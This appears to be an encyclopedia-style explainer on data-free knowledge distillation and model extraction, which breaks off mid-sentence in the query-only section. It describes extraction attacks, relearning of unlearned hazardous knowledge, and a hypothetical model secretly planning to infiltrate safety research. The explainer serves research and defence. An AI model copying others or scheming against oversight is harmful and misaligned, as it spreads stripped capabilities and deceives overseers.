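# Copying a model's capabilities without its training data

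## What it means to copy a model without its training data

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers developed the technique to get most of the performance of a large, slow model from a small one that is cheaper to run, and they usually had the teacher's training data. Data-free distillation is the same procedure done without that data. The copier sends the teacher inputs from some other source, records its outputs, and trains the student on the pairs. The inputs are often synthetic probes, such as random noise, generated images or machine-written questions.

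The original data is often unavailable. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, mention privacy, copyright and confidentiality as reasons, with medical and facial images as the obvious examples. Safety has since become another reason. Some developers of language models now remove text on dangerous subjects from the training data (data filtering), or train a finished model to forget it (unlearning). Distillation is relevant to both because it can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities "even from closed-source models", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The protection gained by withholding a dataset depends on how much a copier can get from the model instead.

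### Models, logits and the distillation loss

The models discussed here are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training data is the set of examples a training program uses to set those numbers. The program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. After training, the network runs on its parameters alone. Large language models go through a long first round of training on general text, called pre-training, and then shorter rounds on selected material, called fine-tuning.

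An image classifier takes a picture and computes one score for each class it can name. A language model takes a stretch of text and computes one score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In both cases the raw scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the modern form of distillation. It uses the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a classifier is unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but far less likely to mistake for a carrot. Suppose the logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1, the exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.01. At T = 4, the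 probabilities are about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. The order is unchanged, but the gap between the two wrong answers is now large enough for a student to learn from.

A hard label is the chosen answer alone, "BMW". A soft label is the whole set of probabilities, and it carries the extra information about which wrong answers are nearly right. The distillation loss measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p, with both softened by the same T. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all the inputs:

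KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. Suppose a student's logits are 5, 0 and 2, so it has the right top answer but ranks carrot above garbage truck. With the hard label, its loss is about 0.055, the same as a perfect copy of the teacher, so the wrong ranking isn't penalized. With the soft label, the KL divergence at T = 1 is 0 for the perfect copy and about 0.08 for this student. At T = 4 the student's divergence is about 0.05. Because the gradients (the nudges to the parameters) shrink roughly as 1/T², Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label loss by T² when they combine it with the hard-label loss, which brings the figure to about 0.85.

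The combination they recommend adds a smaller term for the true label of each example. Someone copying a model without its data generally has no true labels, so this term drops out and the copy learns only from the teacher's outputs, including the mistaken ones. At high temperatures, the loss reduces to the squared difference between the two models' logits, once each set is centred on zero. Some data-free methods train on the logits directly, including the one Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues (2026) propose in *ZOPGA-KD*.

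### The student that never saw a 3

Hinton and colleagues showed how much information soft labels can carry by training networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units each, made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when trained without soft labels, and 74 when trained to match the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

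They then removed every 3 from the transfer set, the images on which the student learns from the teacher. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the threes without having seen one in training. Most of the errors occurred because the student had learned far too low a bias for 3. A bias is a fixed offset that a network adds to the logit of each class. When the researchers raised the bias for 3 by 3.5, total errors fell to 109 and errors on threes fell to 14, so the student recognised 98.6% of the threes.

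The student learned about 3s from the labels on the other digits. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and another 2 the reverse. Over tens of thousands of images, these small probabilities describe what makes a shape look like a 3. In a harder test, with only 7s and 8s in the transfer set, the student misclassified 47.3% of the test images, which fell to 13.2% after a similar correction to the biases.

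The result is striking, but the conditions favored the student. It trained on real handwriting, in which digits share most of their strokes, and it had the teacher's full probabilities. The researchers also chose the bias correction that scored best on a test set containing 3s, which someone without any 3s could not have done. The 87% is therefore the safer figure for what distillation transferred without the correction.

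### Without which data?

The student in that experiment had no images of 3s, but it had plenty of the teacher's other training images. Other work removes something quite different, and "without the data" can mean at least three things.

In the mildest sense, the copier has **no original data** but may use anything else, including real photographs or public text on the same subject. Liu and colleagues require only this in their definition of data-free distillation. They add that the substitute inputs, which they call "alternative data", need not resemble the originals.

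A stricter condition is **no natural data**, where every input is artificial. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) work under this condition in *Diverse Image Priors for Black-box Data-free Knowledge Distillation*. They distinguish it from few-shot methods, which keep a small portion of the original data, and from methods that use a proxy dataset. As a baseline, they trained students on images of pure random noise, with only the teacher's top answer as the label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the student reached 96.5%, against 99.3% for the teacher. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it reached 14%, against 95.2% for the teacher and 10% for guessing.

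The third condition is **no related data**, meaning that none of the inputs relate to the capability the student is to acquire. The example of the missing 3s meets this condition. Subliminal learning is an extreme case, in which a student picks up a trait of its teacher from outputs that have no visible connection to that trait.

These conditions are independent of one another, as a few cases show.

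| Inputs the copier uses | Original? | Natural? | Related to the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real digits with the 3s taken out, to learn 3s | Yes | Yes | No |
| New photographs of the same kinds of object | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random noise | No | No | No |
| Maths problems written by a language model, to learn maths | No | No | Yes |

Confusing the last two rows causes the most trouble. A student model that learns mathematics from machine-written mathematics problems doesn't use the teacher's dataset, but it still trains on plenty of mathematics. Its success is evidence that keeping a dataset secret gives little protection, but not that a student could learn mathematics from questions about gardening.

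### What the copier can see

The copier's prospects also depend on access to the teacher, and here there are three levels.

A copier who has the **parameters** has the whole model. *Open-weight* models have parameters that anyone can download, and the definition in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) also includes enough code to get the full output probabilities for any input. The copier can also train the model further and calculate how a small change to an input would alter the output. That calculation makes it far easier to design good probes.

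A copier with access to a model's **logits** but not its parameters can send inputs and read the scores. Commercial services that offer these scores rarely return all of them. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* that services typically return scores for only the top 5 or 20 tokens. The model they studied has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens.

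A copier who receives **text only**, or only the top answer from a classifier, has no soft labels. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each target in the loss then assigns probability 1 to the token that the teacher happened to produce, so distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's writing. Anyone who copies a leading commercial model is normally in this position, since most of these models do not expose logits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

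In one careful comparison, Nie and colleagues found that training on text transferred more capability than training on logits. They fine-tuned a small language model on school mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to pass that gain on to a student that started from the same base model. Training on the top-scoring logits recovered 12% of the gain. Full logits recovered 56%, even though the student's probabilities matched the teacher's almost perfectly by the KL measure. Training on the teacher's written solutions recovered 96%, probably because they contained the step-by-step reasoning, whereas the logits covered only positions within the prompts. The comparison used a single small teacher, so it is unclear how general the result is, but it shows that less information per token doesn't always mean less capability copied.

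Different authors use "white-box" and "black-box" for different levels of access. Mukherjee and colleagues, who work on images, call the setting black-box when the copier has the model's logits but not its parameters. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) classes access to token probabilities as white-box distillation and uses "black-box" only for access to text alone. A method described as working "in the black-box setting" may therefore need logits that a commercial service withholds.

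### Reading, distilling and retraining

Suppose a language model knows a lot of organic chemistry, and someone has only questions about cooking. "Getting the chemistry out with unrelated data" could mean any of three things this person might do with those questions.

The person could ask the model the cooking questions and read the answers. This doesn't change any model's parameters, and the person learns only the chemistry that the answers reveal.

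The person could instead train a second model, the student, on those answers, which is called distillation. The student can learn the teacher's chemistry only from the answers, or from the probabilities behind them if the copier has those. The missing-3s experiment and subliminal learning are both examples of distillation. In subliminal learning, it matters a great deal whether the teacher and student started from the same parameters (shared initialisation).

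The third option is to train the original model a little further on cooking. Its parameters already contain the chemistry knowledge. If earlier training taught the model to withhold that knowledge, the new round may disrupt that training and cause the model to reveal it again. This option requires access to the parameters or to a service through which the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, whereas the other two need only query access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs.

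An experiment on one of these operations is weak evidence about the others. If a model starts answering chemistry questions again after further training on recipes, that shows it still had the knowledge. It doesn't show whether a fresh student model could have learned the chemistry from the same recipes.

### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Retraining can recover only knowledge the model still has. When a model gives no useful answer on a subject, its answers may not reveal whether the knowledge is absent, because the model never learned it, or suppressed, meaning it is in the parameters but doesn't appear in the outputs.

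Hinton and colleagues argued for thinking of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, apart from any particular set of parameters. This view makes distillation conceivable, but it doesn't account for suppressed knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model until its outputs closely matched those of another that had never been trained on the unwanted material. The first model still relearned that material much faster than the second learned it. One practical test of whether knowledge is absent is therefore whether the model needs about as much training to acquire it as a model that never had it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering text on biological hazards out of pre-training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later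 than treatments applied after training did.

In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if a prompt, a password or some other trigger can bring the answer back without changing the model's parameters, and as erased if nothing of that kind can. When eight models followed instructions to answer falsely, a measurement of their internal states still identified the answer they knew 70 to 87% of the time, compared with 28 to 40% for questions they did not know the answer to. After unlearning, the signal fell to the level of the unknown questions. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some unlearned knowledge, so knowledge that this test classes as erased may be only suppressed by the standard of the relearning test.

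The line between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting is not always sharp. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) includes a middle grade between them, in which knowledge is weakened but not entirely gone, and describes true forgetting in large language models as an open challenge.

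## Three views on whether withholding data protects a capability

Whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or only suppresses it matters for stopping a capability from spreading, and researchers disagree about what to protect. Some want to keep hazardous data away from models, because a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Others want to control access to the models, because people can get answers from a trained model that they would otherwise have looked for in its dataset. A third group tests only whether the knowledge is in the model's parameters, regardless of its outputs, but its members draw opposite conclusions from that test about copying.

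### Keep the data from the model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concerns open-weight models, whose copies a developer can't recall. If the developer has only trained such a model to refuse dangerous questions, or to forget the answers, an attacker may be able to undo that training. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesised that an attacker would have far more trouble with a model that had never learned the material, because there would be nothing to restore.

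Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give a more general reason. They argue that pre-training gives a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training mostly makes those capabilities usable. Once a base model has a capability, it is extremely hard to remove. Filtering the data is meant to avoid the endless contest between developers and attackers that results from adding safeguards afterwards.

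An attacker could get around this by supplying the missing data and training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that a lack of computing power won't stop the attacker for long, since anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The WMDP benchmark, which tests proxies for weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to make, including its datasets, and it is fairly harmless by design. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to what a model gains from it.

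If scarce data is the main obstacle, then the data available to the public matters as well as the data one developer uses. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that a laboratory can leave virus data out of its own training set, but somebody else can fine-tune the released model on that data if it is online. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling the data before it reaches any developer. It sorts biological data into five levels. The vast majority falls into the lowest level, which carries no restrictions. The highest level covers data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than the natural strains.

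Restrictions would increase with the level. At the lower levels, data providers would check who users are and log what they download. At the top two, researchers would work in "trusted research environments", secure computing systems where they run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. The rules would apply to newly created data, because nobody can reliably withdraw what is already public. Part of the proposal's rationale is that governments have a better chance of controlling data than computing power or code, which are widely available, because producing biological data takes money and laboratory skill. Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, also supports managed access to data of this kind.

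Bloomfield and colleagues say the scheme assumes that data gives a model capabilities closely related to what the data contains. For instance, they assume that laboratory measurements of how a virus behaves are especially valuable, because cells and organisms are too complicated to predict this behaviour from the genome alone. But they add that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences without such measurements. They say the levels will need revision if models can generalise that well from one kind of data.

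Language models raise a similar difficulty. Rathi and Radford note that an early model, GPT-2, picked up basic French from English documents containing the occasional French phrase. A filter that removes only documents about a subject may therefore miss brief passages in other documents that a model can learn from, so Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls accurate labelling at scale the critical challenge, and favours methods that confine dangerous knowledge to chosen parameters during training so that developers can delete those parameters later.

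O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge two limits to their case for filtering. First, a filtered model can still use a dangerous fact if someone pastes it into the prompt or gives the model a search tool. They answer that a person with such a tool could usually read the source without the model's help. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even benefit by connecting it to a database of sensitive knowledge for trusted users only. Second, filtering probably suits precise knowledge, such as scientific facts found in a small share of documents, better than tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, since a model needs no specialised facts to be rude.

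### Control access to the model

A dataset is valuable because of what a model can learn from it. According to Liu and colleagues, a well-trained model stores prior information about its training data and the domain it came from. The model can also label new inputs, which the dataset can't do. A copier with query access can therefore make up examples and have the model label them.

In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) apply this argument to the models that secrecy ought to protect best. A company's model may be valuable because its dataset is rare, and a competitor would struggle to collect anything similar. Their method uses a second network to generate images on which teacher and student disagree as much as possible, then trains the student to match the teacher on those images. The copier doesn't need to know what the original images looked like, because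 each disagreement shows something the student hasn't yet learned.

In simple cases, the teacher's answers are provably enough to copy it. Suppose a teacher computes a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, from two input numbers, and the copier doesn't know the weights w₁ and w₂. The copier sends the input (1, 0) and gets back 3, so w₁ is 3. It then sends (0, 1) and gets back −1, so w₂ is −1. The copier can now compute the teacher's score for any input, including those whose labels the teacher had memorised. For example, the score for (2, 5) is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. If the teacher had returned only the sign of each score, the copier would have learned much less.

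Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained teacher models, from simple linear ones to small neural networks, on random inputs with random labels, so the teachers could only memorise. They then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for some of those inputs. The students did better than chance on the withheld inputs, and in some settings got every one right, when there were enough soft labels to determine the teacher's whole function. This is a strong argument that a dataset can leak through a model, but it is little evidence of how students would do on probes on a different subject, because the students' inputs came from the same random source as the withheld ones.

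Some language models can expose their training data more directly, by reciting parts of it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a student model trained on such a model's outputs is, by definition, exposed to that data. A company may therefore keep its training files secret and still reveal some of their contents through the model's answers.

AI companies and governments conclude that access needs protection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a competitor can acquire capabilities by distillation in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them, and that the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If the competitor then releases the copy's parameters, no government can contain the capability. CyberScoop reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies described distillation as the core of Chinese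 companies' AI strategy. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes rewriting a model's visible reasoning to make it less useful to copiers, but still suggests that protection may come to depend on access control and monitoring across whole platforms.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to the model it wants to protect. The campaigns it describes mostly targeted skills such as coding, reasoning and using software tools. A copier could plausibly obtain hazardous knowledge the same way, but a teacher model that refuses dangerous questions gives the copier refusals to train on. A generally capable student model whose owner has removed its safeguards may be a greater danger than copied answers about weapons.

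### Look in the parameters

A refusal leaves open whether the model has the answer. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in a way that does not depend on outputs. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, which nobody could settle by general reasoning. Imagine training and then unlearning a model in our world, where the answer is 1948, and again in a world where it is 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the final parameters give no clue about which world produced them. In symbols:

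I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ is the model's parameters before unlearning, and U(θ) is the parameters afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, it ranges from 0 bits, when the parameters contain no information about Y, to 1 bit, when they determine Y. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can pass every test of its outputs while its parameters still contain the full 1 bit of information about the answer.

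*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes how a language model can retain information about a subject after unlearning. It divides the model into a backbone, which turns text into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those representations into words. Unlearning can make the decoder insensitive to the subject, so that the outputs carry almost no information about it. The representations can still contain that information because they depend only on the backbone.

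Bruce Lee, first author of the relearning paper described earlier, made a broader argument in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (November 2025). Lee argues that networks learn parameters that help with prediction, and that each parameter supports many behaviours at once, so capabilities aren't stored in separate compartments. Lee loosely compares the learned parameters to a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on some question. For a coin of unknown bias, "7 heads in 10 tosses" is such a summary, and no part of it can be traced to the third toss.

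On this account, most unlearning methods change the parameters very little. They cut the connection between a question and its answer but leave the underlying structure in place. Further training then restores the connection, because that is easier than building something new. Lee doubts that robust unlearning that takes little compute is a coherent goal for today's networks. Lee thinks knowledge stays out only if the model never learned it, or if developers damage the model enough to destroy the structure and then rebuild the abilities they want. Lee acknowledges having no formal proof and says even heavy damage doesn't guarantee success.

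Some researchers take this as a warning that hidden knowledge will come back or leak out. Later training, even for an innocent purpose, might bring it back. It might also leak as traits do in subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that inspecting the content of the training data may not reveal the problem. Soft labels make a leak easier to imagine. Suppose a teacher has learned never to mention a company's secret site in Leeds, and the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for each word of "The company has an office in York." For the last word, the teacher may still give Leeds an unusually high probability, and the student would learn from it.

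Lee draws the opposite conclusion about distillation. A student that starts from random parameters inherits none of the teacher's structure and has to build its own from the teacher's outputs. Lee speculates that networks interpolate, filling in the space between their training examples. If the teacher's outputs contain only safe behaviour, the student would learn to cover only that space, and the hidden capability may lie outside it. So a developer could suppress a capability and then distil the model into a fresh student, as Lee and colleagues did in their unlearn-then-distil experiments.

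Lee wants this to support what safety researchers call inability arguments, which rest on what a system can't do rather than what it chooses not to do. For example, a model secretly planning to infiltrate safety research could do less harm if it didn't know where researchers discuss their work. Lee also hopes that distilling a deceptive model could make an honest one more likely, because the student would learn only the teacher's pretence of honesty.

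The weak point in Lee's argument is the condition that the outputs show only safe behaviour. In the missing-3s experiment, the student learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities for other digits. That teacher's outputs weren't suppressed, so the experiment doesn't refute Lee's argument. But it does mean that suppression has to cover the small probabilities on related subjects as well as the visible answers.

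### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments can address.

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks partly by how close their probes are to the teacher's original data, from queries in the teacher's own domain to wholly synthetic ones. Before building their probe generator, Truong and colleagues tried existing image datasets and found that, for complex tasks, similarity to the teacher's data seemed critical. They suggested that copying with a good substitute dataset might cost nearly as much as training from scratch. If copiers need close probes, scarce data protects a model in two ways, because both the original data and suitable probes are hard to get. Scarcity offers little protection against someone who can easily generate probes and has access to a teacher trained on the data.

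The concern that a capability can leak through unrelated outputs depends heavily on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general this effect is. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper reports that the effect disappears when all the parameters are trained, and calls it an unstable channel. Transferring a fondness for cats, a typical trait in these experiments, is also very different from transferring a working knowledge of chemistry.

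Lee also argues for using a fresh student because subliminal learning fails between models with different starting parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), however, reports that preferences do pass between such models, including models of different sizes. If that result holds widely, Lee loses this argument, but the unlearn-then-distil experiments would still support the method.

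Deeb and Roger tested whether suppression survives further training by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and checking whether others returned. The facts were independent of one another but of the same general kind. It would be more troubling if training on wholly unrelated text also brought back forgotten facts, because a customer could then restore dangerous knowledge by accident while adapting a model to answer questions about insurance.

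A developer can filter its own data, but it can't stop another developer from training on everything. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to run short of good material, but a model that knows the subject might write that material for them. Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal for graded access to pathogen data already accounts for something similar. It would bar researchers from taking the parameters of any model trained on highly hazardous data out of the secure environments, a rule that makes sense only if such a model can be as dangerous as the data itself.

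## How image classifiers are copied without any images

The argument for guarding models as well as datasets assumes that a copier can make up inputs that are useful for training. Researchers worked out how to do this for image classifiers, mostly from 2019 onwards. Most of their experiments use a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which researchers usually scale to 224 by 224 pixels.

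In nearly all of this work, the student starts from random parameters and gets no real images until the final test. Random noise was a poor input in Vo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 baseline, and it fails almost completely on CIFAR-100. In *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* (2020), a student that learned from noise images scored 1.23% on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 1%. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, and a teacher's outputs on noise reveal little about how it tells a fox from a wolf. The copier needs better inputs, which the teacher can help find.

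### Optimising noise until the teacher recognises it

In ordinary training, the images stay fixed and a program adjusts the network's parameters. Model inversion does the reverse. The copier keeps the teacher's parameters fixed, starts from an image of random noise, and picks an output that the teacher should give. A program calculates how each pixel would have to change to bring the teacher's output closer to that target, changes all the pixels slightly, and repeats this, often thousands of times. In symbols, the program looks for the image

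x̂ = argminₓ H(y, T(x)), where H(y, p) = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln pᵢ

Here T(x) is the teacher's set of probabilities for image x, and y is the target. H is the cross-entropy, which falls as the teacher's probabilities approach the target. The calculation requires the teacher's parameters. Attackers can also use inversion to expose private training data, but a copier only needs images that a student can learn from.

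The obvious target is a hard label, such as 100% cat. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, used soft labels instead, and worked out plausible ones from the teacher's last layer. That layer has a list of weights wₖ for each class k, which acts as a template for the class. The similarity between two classes is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

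C(i, j) = wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

The template for "cat" should be much more similar to the one for "dog" than to the one for "aeroplane". Nayak and colleagues rescaled these similarities and used them as the settings of a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. A draw for "cat" might be 0.7 cat and 0.2 dog, with the remaining 0.1 spread across the other classes. The program then optimised noise until the teacher gave roughly those probabilities.

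A student trained on 24,000 of these synthetic images reached 98.77% accuracy on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with 99.34% for the teacher. The gap was larger on CIFAR-10, where a student trained on 40,000 synthetic images reached 69.56%, compared with 83.03% for the teacher and 80.08% for the same student distilled on real images. Students did consistently worse when the targets were made from hard labels. Most of the images looked nothing like photographs because the objective had no term for realism.

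In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) found a much better guide in the teacher's batch-normalisation layers. Most image classifiers of the time were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and most of these had such layers. A batch-normalisation layer keeps the network's intermediate values, called activations, in a steady range. To do this, it stores a running mean and variance of the activations that the training images produce. These figures stay in the finished model, so someone who has the parameters but not the dataset still has a statistical summary of the dataset at many depths of the network.

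Their method, DeepInversion, adds a penalty for synthetic images whose activations don't match that summary:

R(x̂) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x̂) − μₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σₗ²(x̂) − σₗ²‖

The terms μₗ(x̂) and σₗ²(x̂) are the mean and variance that a batch of synthetic images produces at layer l, and μₗ and σₗ² are the stored values. If a filter that responds to fur averaged 0.4 over the training images but averages 1.9 over the synthetic ones, it adds a mismatch of 1.5, and the program changes the pixels to reduce that mismatch.

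Yin and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time, using a CIFAR-10 teacher with 95.42% accuracy. When they only optimised noise towards a class, the student reached 13.61%. Penalties on jagged, unnatural pixels raised this to 29.98%, and the batch-normalisation penalty raised it to 91.43%. A final term, which favours images on which student and teacher disagree, brought it to 93.26%.

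A ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 77.26% on ImageNet. Researchers inverted it to make 140,000 images, and a new network of the same design reached 73.8% after 250 passes through them. With 90 passes it reached 68.0%, whereas training on 127,000 real photographs from the public MS COCO collection gave 72.3%. Someone copying a classifier of everyday objects would therefore have done better to download ordinary photographs.

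The synthetic images captured more than the quirks of one network. VGG-11, an older classifier, identified the intended object in 80.1% of them, but in only 6.7% of images made without the batch-normalisation penalty. The main drawback was the computing time. Each image needs its own optimisation, and generating 215,000 ImageNet-sized images took 2,800 hours on one graphics processor, or about 47 seconds each. Starting at half the resolution cut the total to about 260 hours.

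### Training a generator on the teacher's confidence

A generator spreads the cost over all the images. It is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and after training it can produce new pictures almost instantly. Generators usually learn by competing against a second network, which tries to tell their pictures from real ones, but a copier has no real ones to show it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Learning of Student Networks*, replaced the second network with the fixed teacher. They trained the generator to reduce a sum of three losses:

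L = L₁ + αL₂ + βL₃

The loss L₁ is lower when the teacher is more confident in its answers. It is the average of −ln p over the images, where p is the probability the teacher gives its top answer. For an image with p = 0.9, −ln p is about 0.11, and for one with p = 0.3 it is about 1.20.

L₂ rewards strong activations just before the teacher's last layer, because the teacher's filters tend to respond more strongly to real patterns than to random ones. The loss is minus the total size of these activations, averaged over the batch.

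L₃ encourages variety and equals Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ, where p̄ₖ is the average probability of class k over a batch. It is 0 if the teacher is certain that every image is a cat, and with ten classes it reaches its minimum of −ln 10, or about −2.30, when the batch covers them equally. Without this term, a generator could keep the other two losses low by producing the same convincing cat every time. The constants α and β set the relative importance of the losses.

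A student trained on the generator's images reached 92.22% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the teacher's 95.58%, and 74.47% on CIFAR-100, compared with the teacher's 77.84%. The method requires access to the teacher's parameters, because the generator learns from gradients that pass through the teacher and L₂ is computed from the teacher's internal activations. Chen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that it suits teachers whose parameters are hidden.

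### Searching for disagreement

Images that the teacher classifies confidently are limited as training material because they tend to be typical examples, and a student can learn to classify those long before it learns where one class ends and the next begins. Fang, Song and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* that the losses above depend only on the teacher and ignore what the student already knows.

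Their alternative is to train the generator to look for disagreement between student and teacher, as Truong and colleagues later did. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), a survey, credits Micaelli and Storkey with the first method of this kind, which measures disagreement by the KL divergence. Fang and colleagues average the absolute differences between the two models' outputs. Written as a min-max problem, the method is

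min_S max_G E_z [ (1/n) Σᵢ |T(G(z))ᵢ − S(G(z))ᵢ| ]

The generator G turns random numbers z into an image, T and S are the teacher and student, n is the number of outputs, and E_z is the average over many draws of z. Training alternates between five steps in which the student reduces the disagreement while the generator stays fixed, and one step in which the generator increases it while the student stays fixed. If the generator starts repeating images, the student quickly learns them, the disagreement falls, and the generator has to produce something else.

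Fang and colleagues chose absolute differences because the gradient of a squared difference shrinks towards zero as the student learns to match the teacher on a batch of images, leaving the generator with hardly any signal about where to search next. For a difference of 0.01, the squared error has a gradient of 0.02, while the absolute error has a gradient of 1 however small the gap.

They also give an argument for why this should work. If the generator always finds the hardest images, the disagreement on those images is at least as large as the average over all possible images, so reducing it lowers the maximum possible average. But the generator isn't guaranteed to find the hardest images, and the average includes every arrangement of pixels, while a copier only cares about photographs.

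The student reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (teacher 95.5%) and 67.7% on CIFAR-100 (teacher 77.5%). People couldn't recognise anything in the generated pictures. When Fang and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method, they got 88.5% and 61.4%, well below its published results. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore reflect settings such as batch size and training time more than the methods themselves.

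The same paper also tests real photographs as probes. With scenes of city streets, the student reached 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 13.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.2% and 69.0% with photographs related to the original classes. Unrecognisable pictures chosen with the teacher's help were far more useful than the street scenes. On MNIST the subject barely mattered, since a student that learned from pictures of clothing recognised 95.7% of handwritten digits, against 98.9% for its teacher. Results on digits are therefore a poor guide to whether unrelated probes can transfer anything more complicated.

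The method also works on tasks other than naming an object. Fang and colleagues copied a model that labels every pixel of a road scene as car, pole, traffic light and so on. Their generator learned to put traffic lights on poles. On a standard measure of overlap with the correct labels, the teacher scored 0.594 and the student scored 0.535, the same as a student distilled on the original images.

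By 2021, copying a CIFAR-10 classifier from its parameters was nearly a solved problem. *Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports a student with 95.19% accuracy, which is 99.63% of its teacher's. On CIFAR-100, *Large-Scale Generative Data-Free Distillation* had already reached 76.42% with one generator and 77.02% with several. Later work has closed most of the remaining gap. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports students that score 95.52% on CIFAR-10 and 77.70% on CIFAR-100, against 95.70% and 77.94% for their teachers. Students of the same design trained on the real images scored slightly lower, at 95.20% and 77.10%.

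Generators still produce better images for some classes than others. Lyu and colleagues found that one generator, partway through training, produced fairly clear birds and frogs while weaker classes were still abstract noise. They attribute this to the teacher's uneven accuracy and to generators' tendency to rely on a few spatial frequencies, the coarse or fine patterns that make up an image. To reduce the imbalance, they randomly vary the strength of those frequencies and mix them between classes during training.

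### Copying through queries alone

All these methods calculate gradients through the teacher, which requires its parameters. A copier with only query access can instead estimate the gradients by altering an image slightly and measuring how the teacher's output changes.

Truong and colleagues do this in their disagreement method, known as DFME, and so does *MAZE* (2020), which appeared at about the same time. Let L(x) be the disagreement between teacher and student on image x. The copier queries the teacher on x and again on copies of x shifted slightly in random directions. The estimate is

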